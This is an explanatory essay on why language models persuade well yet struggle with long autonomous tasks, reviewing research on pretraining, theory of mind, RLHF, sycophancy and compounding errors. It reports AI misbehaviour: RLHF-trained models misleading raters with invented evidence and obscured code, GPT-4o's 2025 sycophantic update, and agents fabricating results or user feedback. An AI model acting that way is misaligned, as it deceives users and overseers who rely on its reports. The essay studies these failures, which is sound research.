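This makes the shortage less permanent than it looked in early 2025. People never wrote down most of the steps, but once models could finish a fair number of programming tasks, developers could use them to generate records of the steps. This method works best where a program can check the result. Public pull requests don't supply records of work in administration and finance, which companies keep private, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. Agents also began to learn by reinforcement learning in similar environments during this period, so we cannot determine from their improvement in 2025 and 2026 how much the new pretraining data contributed.

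### Does reading arguments make a model persuasive?

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, that models argue well because they have read so much argument. One kind of text can make up much of the corpus without teaching a model much. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the most common kinds of page were not the most useful, at least for answering questions. They searched for the mixture of formats that would do best on two standard tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense. The resulting mixture reduced product pages from 11.5 to 5.3 percent and raised academic writing from 2.7 to 16.9 percent. Models trained on a corpus rebalanced by both topic and format averaged 54.6 percent on nine tests, compared with 51.6 percent for the original corpus.

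Like tutorials, argumentative text lacks feedback. An advertisement does not record whether anyone bought the product, and an editorial does not record how many readers changed their minds. Comment threads sometimes include replies, but people rarely say that they have been persuaded. If missing outcomes alone made a skill hard to learn, models should be bad at persuasion too.

The difference may be that a finished argument is most of what a persuader needs to produce. A model can imitate an editorial without knowing about the author's discarded drafts, and the result is still an editorial. It can imitate a short finished program in the same way, and models were good at short programs early on. A long job is different because the agent must respond to results that nobody could have written into the instructions. This would explain why the same kind of training text was good enough for persuasion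 but not for autonomous work. However, this explanation is inferred from what the documents contain, and no experiment described so far has tested it.

A proper test would compare two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, one on an ordinary corpus and one on a corpus without arguments and advertising. Researchers would have to replace the removed text with neutral text on the same topics, or the second model would also know less about politics. WebOrganizer's formats would be too coarse for selecting what to remove, because a news report can quote an argument in full while a personal blog may contain none. Both models would then need the same fine-tuning, with no examples of persuasion, before talking to randomly assigned people and attempting the same agent tasks. Training a second pair with trajectories added would test both halves of the data explanation together.

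It is not clear whether anyone has run this experiment. Wettig and colleagues used part of the method when they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, but they focused on question answering and did not measure persuasion. Their larger models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, were cheap to train at 183 hours of processor time each, but models that small might not persuade anyone, whatever their training data. A convincing version would need several models large enough to hold a good conversation, and training those from scratch is expensive.

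It is also hard to predict how persuasive a model would be if it were trained without advertisements or opinion columns. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 suggest that models persuade people largely by supplying factual claims. If so, encyclopedias, academic papers and news reports may teach them as much about persuasion as editorials do, and the model might be nearly as persuasive as one trained on millions of advertisements and columns.

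## Whether predicting text teaches a model about its readers

Advertisements and editorials may carry information about their intended readers, even though they seldom record whether they changed anyone's mind. Writers choose words to achieve something with a particular audience, so inferring what the writer wants and what the audience already thinks makes those words easier to predict. Forum threads and letters often include the audience's replies, which are easier to predict with knowledge of how people react. If this argument is right, a model could learn a good deal about persuasion from pretraining alone.

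### One sentence, two audiences

Suppose a resident supports a plan to close Mill Lane to cars and writes two letters about it, each containing the words "I support the plan because". In the letter that begins "Dear fellow shopkeepers", the next words are probably about customers, who stop to look in windows when they are on foot. In the letter that begins "Dear parents", they are probably about children walking to school.

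Training rewards a model for using the greeting. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Say that half the letters go to shopkeepers and half to parents, and that the next word is "customers" in 90 percent of the first group and "children" in the other 10 percent, with the reverse for parents. A model that ignores the greeting can do no better than giving each word 50 percent:

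average penalty, ignoring the greeting = −ln 0.5 = 0.69

average penalty, using the greeting = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

But the penalty would fall just as far if the model had learned only that "children" tends to follow "parents", without any idea of what parents want or of how wanting something leads a person to support a plan. The letter also reflects what its writer thought would appeal to parents, and the writer may have been wrong.

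Replies correct some of those mistakes but can introduce others. Landlords on a forum will applaud an attack on rent control because they already agreed with it. A model can learn from such threads which arguments people applaud without learning which ones change minds.

### Andreas's case for modeling the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out the part of this argument that concerns writers. He treats a text as the work of someone who has beliefs (B) and desires (D), forms an intention to communicate something (I), and then produces an utterance (U). A language model is trained only on the utterances, so what it learns to approximate is

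p(U) = the sum, over all possible B, D and I, of p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

A good guess about beliefs, desires and intentions makes the next word easier to predict, even though nobody labels them in the training text. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of these states, both for the writer and for other people in the text. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

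Andreas demonstrated the idea with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without information about who wrote them. Early in an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

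He also drew on experiments with real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was favorable with 92 percent accuracy. Setting that unit to its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues tested models on questions that people often answer wrongly online. The share of true answers rose from about 38 to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

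Andreas was cautious about how broadly this applies. The experiments, all in English, show narrow representations useful for particular tasks, and 42 percent of Professor Smith's answers were still wrong. Andreas also listed planning and long-term memory among the things the models of 2022 lacked for making decisions on their own. On his account, we should therefore expect something like the uneven profile, in which a model can write like a person with a goal but cannot do the work of reaching it.

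His formula has no term for the reader, and the encyclopedia, the reviews and Professor Smith are all evidence about writers. The definition of a communicative intention does involve getting other people to act, and his first claim covers people whom the text mentions, which might include the recipient of a letter. But we need a further assumption to conclude that models also represent the beliefs of a reader who never appears in the text.

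### Predicting a belief and changing it

Psychologists call the ability to understand behavior in terms of beliefs and desires "theory of mind". In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and somebody moves it to a box. The participant has to predict where Sally will look for it. The answer is the basket, and a participant can get it right just by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

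A persuader has a harder job. Making Sally look in the box means finding something to do or tell her that will change what she believes. Researchers call this planning theory of mind. For a persuader it amounts to finding

the message m that maximizes P(reader agrees | m, what the reader knows and wants)

Predicting text can give a model an estimate of that probability, although the landlords' forum shows how the estimate might be wrong. Prediction doesn't directly train the model to search for the best message, or to detect when it lacks information about what the reader wants and should ask. Imitating the training text may partly make up for this, since its writers had already chosen their messages.

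### A game with three proposals

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game that requires this kind of planning. The persuader has up to eight messages to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. Two of those four help the persuader and two help a rival proposal.

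Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust, and gives a proposal one point for each that it raises and minus one for each that it lowers. The persuader wants proposal A. In this example the useful facts are that A raises speed and C lowers safety, and the harmful ones are that B raises both speed and trust:

| Proposal | Score at the start | After the two useful facts | After all four facts |
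|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts with C, moves to A if the persuader reveals the right two facts, and moves to B if the persuader reveals everything. Praising A at length is therefore no use. A persuader who reveals six facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins about 7.5 percent of the time:

(7/9)⁶ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶] ≈ 0.075

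The first factor is the chance of never revealing a harmful fact. The second is the chance that both useful facts come up among the seven that remain.

In the first study, the target was a bot that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and values but never offered information unprompted. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values on screen. In the "hidden" condition, they had to ask about them.

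OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, won 78 percent of the revealed games, compared with 22 percent for human participants. People won 29 percent of the hidden games, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than chance. It shared about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. People also did better as the conversation went on, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

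A hint that questions might be useful did not raise o1-preview's success rate, but an example of a well-played game raised it to 60 percent. When Moore and colleagues made it choose at every turn between asking and revealing, it won 80 percent of its games. With only 20 games behind each figure, these results suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had them and that it failed mainly because it didn't ask. Failing to ask is a smaller deficit than having no model of other minds. It would also hurt an agent on a long job, where much of the work is finding out what one doesn't yet know.

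### Real people as targets

A follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 first on the bot and then, in two more experiments, on people. In the second experiment, the human targets played a role with values the researchers assigned, and received a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, they acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games the persuader won. Human persuaders' results against the bot come from the earlier study.

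| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29 | 6 |
| Bot | Revealed | 22 | 65 |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 34 | 51 |
| Person playing a role | Revealed | 35 | 66 |
| Person with own views | Hidden | 37 | 43 |
| Person with own views | Revealed | 54 | 94 |

Against the bot, o3 failed in the same way as o1-preview. Against people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed games. In the hidden role-play games, it asked an average of 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and revealed 1.9 facts.

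The information people gave o3 does not seem to explain its success. Human targets do volunteer information, and o3 is good at using it, but if that were the explanation, the facts o3 chose should have convinced the bot as well. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation and found that o3 would have won just 2 percent of the hidden role-play games, compared with the 51 percent it actually won. Human persuaders would also have won 2 percent, compared with their actual 34 percent.

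Some of this difference comes from politeness. When two proposals were equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas people may have gone along with the persuader because they lost nothing by doing so. Judged by their assigned values, the role-players almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose better, so they were not being fooled. In other conversations, o3 seems to have tried to influence the target's values instead of addressing the facts, for example by arguing that tight safety controls can hide problems.

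Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They suggest that it relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause a choice. Its failure against the bot supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that o3 did not display this skill in one demanding setting. The researchers acknowledge that poor planning, limited memory or an unusually unhelpful conversation partner could explain the failure. Reframing someone's values might also depend on a good sense of what that person cares about, which the comparison with the bot cannot detect because the bot's values are fixed.

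The human persuaders showed they could question a target carefully, averaging 6.1 questions in the hidden games against the bot, but they asked real people fewer than two. If people who have this skill hardly use it in ordinary persuasion, a model loses little by lacking it.

The results with real people are also less certain than they look in the table. The researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice did not fit the target's values, which removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. The 94 percent figure is based on 18 games.

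### GPT-5 and the laptop in the break room

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in the reception area. The model can do this by putting Olivia and the laptop in the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to the reception area.

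GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of the tasks that required a false belief, compared with about 55 percent for the human participants. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what, which allows a direct comparison between predicting beliefs and producing them. The table shows the percentage of false-belief tasks each model passed, counting a story as passed only if every answer was right.

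| Model | Questions about a story | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

All four models predicted beliefs about equally well, but their ability to produce beliefs varied widely, so prediction and planning are different skills in practice. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have benefited from training as an agent. If so, its planning ability came largely from later training rather than from predicting text.

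The study is consistent with the results of the three-proposal game. The characters go where the model sends them and believe exactly what they have seen, so the task never requires finding out what anyone thinks or wants. That makes it closer to the game's revealed condition, where o1-preview and o3 also beat people. The characters have no values to appeal to or reasons to resist, and the task rewards keeping careful track of who was in which room. The human participants may also have been at a disadvantage. They did so poorly on a text version in a pilot that the researchers built them a drag-and-drop interface. GPT-5's success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, which would be odd if it were applying one general understanding of belief.

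### How much reader modeling explains

Predicting text probably does teach models to write for an audience. Andreas's examples show models picking up a writer's attitude from context and continuing the text with the same attitude, and choosing different reasons for shopkeepers and parents takes much the same ability. This would help explain why models sounded natural in conversation so early. It explains much less well why people changed their minds. In the one set of experiments that controlled what the persuader knew, o3 persuaded real people using mostly the wrong facts for the game.

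Large experiments on political persuasion have also measured only a small benefit from giving a model personal information about the listener. o3's much larger gain, from 43 to 94 percent when it could see what the targets wanted, may be partly due to the tiny sample, and it was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusions. The kind of information also matters, because survey answers about the exact things at stake in a choice are a far better guide than someone's age or party.

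The small benefit of giving models facts about a reader counts against the idea that they succeed by tailoring arguments to each person. Pretraining may still have taught them what convinces people in general. A model that represents the average reader accurately would gain little from facts about a particular reader but could still be persuasive.

Researchers could test tailoring directly by giving a model accurate descriptions of some listeners and somebody else's description for others, without telling it which were which. If modeling the individual causes persuasion, the accurate descriptions should change opinions clearly more than the swapped ones. If both work equally well, tailoring adds little. Moore and colleagues propose varying how carefully targets think about the messages, and expect human persuaders to do better than models like o3 when targets are more reflective.

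To test whether a model has a general picture of its readers, researchers would need to look inside it, as Radford and colleagues did with a model trained on product reviews. They would search for an internal representation of what the audience believes, alter it, and check whether the model's arguments became less convincing while their length and number of facts stayed the same. Running this test on intermediate versions of an open model, such as those released for Olmo 3, would also show whether the representation exists at the end of pretraining or appears only after training on people's preferences.

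## Training on human approval, 2017 to 2025

Pretraining text rarely records how readers responded to it. Preference optimization, which trains a model on raters' choices between answers, adds that information. It therefore seems the most likely stage of training to teach a model to persuade people, if any stage does.

The method is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It dates from work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and it was usually the last stage of training for a few years after Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT in 2022.

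### From a choice to a reward

Suppose someone asks why the leaves on their tomato plants have turned yellow. Answer A blames a lack of nitrogen and lists three steps to fix it. Answer B says that several things could be responsible and asks how often the plants get water. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction about raters:

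P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) = 0.73

The reward model therefore predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the prediction. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made.

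They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximizing

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL(new model, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's. A larger β weakens the penalty on this difference, so training can change the model more. Without the penalty, the model could settle on odd text that the reward model overrates.

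This goal has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gives the confident answer A 20 percent of the time and the cautious answer B 80 percent of the time, then after training

share of A = 0.2 × e^(1.5β) ÷ (0.2 × e^(1.5β) + 0.8 × e^(0.5β))

The share of confident answers doubles to 40 percent with β at 1 and reaches 83 percent with β at 3. At the higher setting, the model seldom gives the cautious answer, even though more than a quarter of raters preferred it. The scores also don't reflect whether the plants recovered, because the raters chose before anyone had tried the fertilizer.

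### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on approval improves answers or only makes them more convincing. The study used small models, with 7 billion parameters, on two kinds of task with known right answers. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each.

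The researchers used three stand-ins for human approval. One reading model learned from a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. Another learned from a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reasonably approximated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

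In the main study, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. All the raters earned more for correct judgments, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how their judgments changed.

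| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. In every setting, at least 71 percent of raters made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the result. The raters also kept trying, using their full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

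The last column covers only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong. In the first row, approval of those answers rose by 24 points while overall approval rose by 6, which suggests that raters approved fewer of the right answers. Training may have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, rather than making every argument stronger.

The arguments for wrong answers improved in some ways. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it kept to one side, and raters found its invented evidence more believable. One rater cited its made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read. One incorrect program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The version from before training had passed 58.3 percent, but its mistake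 was easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. This time correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the models misled raters much less often when they were wrong. The reading model's explanations for its wrong answers were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure, because it had not been rewarded for good explanations.

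This comparison comes close to testing the claim about training signals, because the researchers changed the reward and the model's skills changed with it. Training for approval made arguments more convincing but did not improve answers, while training for correctness improved only the answers. Both tasks were short, though, so the experiment does not show how either reward would affect performance on work that takes a day.

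### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading experiments and found a serious problem (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward model was given a question, two possible answers and an argument, but never the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model saw only the opening of each passage during training. GPT-4o estimated that in 86 to 88 percent of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to settle the question.

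When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. With Llama 3.1 but without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

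Wen and colleagues told the critics that limiting the information was deliberate, because human raters often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions these limits and presents the training as standard practice. They found a milder version of the issue in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. The model also had to fit its programs into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters struggled to read.

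The critique changes the explanation for the result more than the result itself. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the original raters' mistakes still need explaining. They probably arose because the reading model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could only make answers more plausible. Once both models had the passage, answering correctly was a good way to earn approval. Training on approval should therefore favor persuasion over competence most strongly when a task is hard for the model to do and hard for the judge to check, as long software jobs often are.

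It is not clear whether anyone has repeated the human study with a larger model. A related experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, about 10 percent for weasel words and between 4 and 6 percent for the others. This supports the idea that training can raise ratings while making answers less honest, but more weasel words do not necessarily mean that more readers believed the answers.

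### GPT-4o in April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

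The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

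Before its release, the update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users in the trial liked it, and user approval had also helped to train the model.

This is strong evidence that sycophancy can get past a large developer's checks, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report comparing the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. That signal also differs from paid ratings, because users judge replies to their own messages, often about their own plans and opinions, while a paid rater may be reading a stranger's prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces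 more sycophancy. Raters may favor answers that match what they already believe, and people who write a mistake into a prompt presumably believe it.

### How much do raters reward agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to questions with known answers. For each prompt, they collected 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the corrections did on the rest.

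They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On prompts where the reward model scored endorsement higher, choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic. On the others, it made the answer more truthful. So optimization strengthens whichever tendency the reward already has, as in the tomato example. But a model that almost never endorses the mistake will change very little, even if the reward model gives endorsement a higher score.

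The raters' own choices show a weaker preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. They calculated how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's collection of crowdworker judgments, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right.

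The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so this fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion. But Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were only asked to imagine that they had written the request, showed a larger gap overall than Chatbot Arena's voters, and the collections differ in many other ways.

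Using a model instead of human raters to score responses may also cause the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with another model as the judge, using scoring instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony favored avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, these models agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained with the opposite instructions. The effect is small, given that the researchers deliberately picked values likely to encourage agreement.

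They also measured 14 existing models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent, so modern training doesn't inevitably produce a high level of sycophancy. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these rates don't show how often the models flatter real people.

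### If raters reward agreement, why would models persuade?

These findings make it harder to explain persuasive skill as a result of approval training. Agreeing with people is nearly the opposite of persuading them, and a model that gives way to anyone with a firm opinion will not persuade many people. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0 percent from users who seemed open to it.

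Training on approval can have three results that are easy to confuse. The model can get its answer accepted, as when a user who does not know the capital of Australia believes the model's confident but false reply that it is Sydney. It can agree with a user who already says the capital is Sydney. Or it can change a user's mind, by talking someone who correctly says Canberra into believing it is Sydney.

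Sycophancy cannot explain why Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers, because the raters had not told the model which answer they favored. A reader may also accept an answer because it comes with an explanation, however the model was trained. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more answers to be correct when they could see the model's reasoning or an explanation, although only half of the answers were right. They were misled least when the explanation gave points for and against the answer.

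The best reply to the objection is that preference training affects both which side a model takes and how well it presents that side. In persuasion experiments, the researchers choose the side, so a model told to argue for a new tax cannot please an opponent by agreeing. It can still be clear and consistent and respond to what the person just wrote. Raters had many chances to reward those qualities. In the three collections of comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable 40 to 70 percent of the time, so raters must have had some other reason for preferring one.

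The reward model in Wen and colleagues' training setup scored arguments without access to the source. This flaw also makes the setup more relevant to persuasion, because a person in a nine-minute political chat similarly has little chance to check claims about wages or crime. A model that had learned to satisfy the reward model would have practiced something quite close to that conversation.

This reply still doesn't fully account for the difference between acceptance and persuasion. A rater choosing between two answers about a story has no stake in either, but someone with a long-held view of immigration may look for reasons to reject an argument. Arguments that work on the rater might therefore fail with that person. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by about three points in persuasiveness. OpenAI retrained the model for each major update, so the difference is a hint that later training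 matters, but it doesn't show which part of that training was responsible.

A better comparison would use an open model saved immediately before and after preference training. Both versions would argue for the same positions with randomly assigned people, and a separate test would measure how often each version agreed with users' mistakes. If the later version were both more sycophantic and more persuasive when instructed to persuade, the objection would be much weaker. If it were only more sycophantic, persuasive skill would have to come from pretraining, imitation of good answers, or the instructions themselves.

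Training on approval does much less to help an agent work alone. The contractors who trained InstructGPT compared single answers, and those comparisons can't show whether the fortieth action in a long job was a mistake. If raters compared two agents' final reports instead, a rater with ten minutes to read them would probably prefer the clearer and more confident one, and might not discover that the program it describes doesn't run.

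## Why errors ruin long tasks but not persuasive messages

One bad action can ruin a long job even if a model performs every other action well. People saw this in the spring of 2023, when they began letting language models run unsupervised. On March 30, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a program that gives GPT-4 a goal and lets it choose and carry out its own tasks. The investor Yohei Nakajima wrote a simpler program of the same kind, called BabyAGI. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that these programs looped continuously and could quickly run up a large bill with OpenAI.

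Both agents performed poorly in Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*. A reviewer asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website and told it that the company collected no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had written a privacy policy listing the personal data the company might collect. In another session, it planned to test a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it reported revising the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. BabyAGI was supposed to write five tutorials, but it wrote the first, changed the list and started again at number one.

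In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran a more careful test. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, four of them on the easiest task, finding a password in a file system. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but then repeated a command that had already failed, invented a result, or misdiagnosed an error.

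In one run, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the agent's messages. The agent drafted a fluent invitation that praised the student's work, but the email was useless because the agent had researched a different person with the same name. It then built an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site. The run took more than a hundred actions, and writing persuasive prose was among the easier ones.

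### Multiplying the steps

The simplest explanation for these failures is arithmetic. Suppose a task has t steps and the model carries out each one correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. If every step is necessary, the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, then

P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^t

The 50 percent horizon is the number of steps at which this probability falls to one half. Taking logarithms of p^t = 0.5 gives

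t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent lengthens the horizon tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, though a test of single steps would barely show the improvement. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Halving the error rate every seven months would therefore be enough to produce the seven-month doubling that Kwa and colleagues measured.

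Sinha and colleagues used this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They note that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula can support optimism or pessimism, depending on whether one expects p to stay fixed.

The chance of success also depends on what counts as a step. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a 1 percent chance of ruining it, only about one answer in 23,000 would survive, and models clearly do better than that. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key decisions determine whether an answer is right, because most tokens are either easy to predict from context or harmless to get wrong. With ten such decisions and a 1 percent risk of error at each, the answer would be right about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10). The formula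 is therefore consistent with models writing long, coherent essays. A long computer task is harder if it contains more decisions that have to be right.

### Adding up an argument

A persuasive conversation has a different structure, because its parts roughly add. Suppose a model makes 20 claims of equal weight, and together they would move the listener by 10 points. If four of them have no effect, the listener still moves by 8 points, so the model has lost a fifth of the effect. Now suppose an agent has 20 necessary steps and carries out each correctly 80 percent of the time. It also gets four wrong on average, but its chance of finishing is

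0.8^20 = 0.012

or about 1 percent. The same error rate costs the persuader a fifth of its result and costs the agent nearly everything.

This example uses assumed numbers, and it doesn't hold in every conversation. Two claims may make the same point, so the second adds little. A listener who catches one lie may also stop believing everything else. Suppose the four bad claims are false, the listener has a 10 percent chance of catching each, and catching one cancels the whole effect. The listener misses all four 66 percent of the time (0.9^4), so the expected shift is about 5 points. If the listener catches each false claim half the time, the expected shift is only half a point, and errors ruin the argument almost as easily as they ruin the agent's task.

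The idea that each extra claim adds to a message's persuasive effect therefore holds only if people don't notice the errors, which is plausible in a short chat about politics. That idea still has to be checked against the persuasion experiments of 2024 and 2025.

An error doesn't always ruin an agent's whole task. Half of a report may still be useful, and an agent that runs its program and sees an error can fix it. A persuader also gets regular feedback, because the listener replies after every message and may say which point was unconvincing, but the model may not use it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. In a debate, though, the model can drop a weak point and make a new one without repairing anything.

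### A running sum

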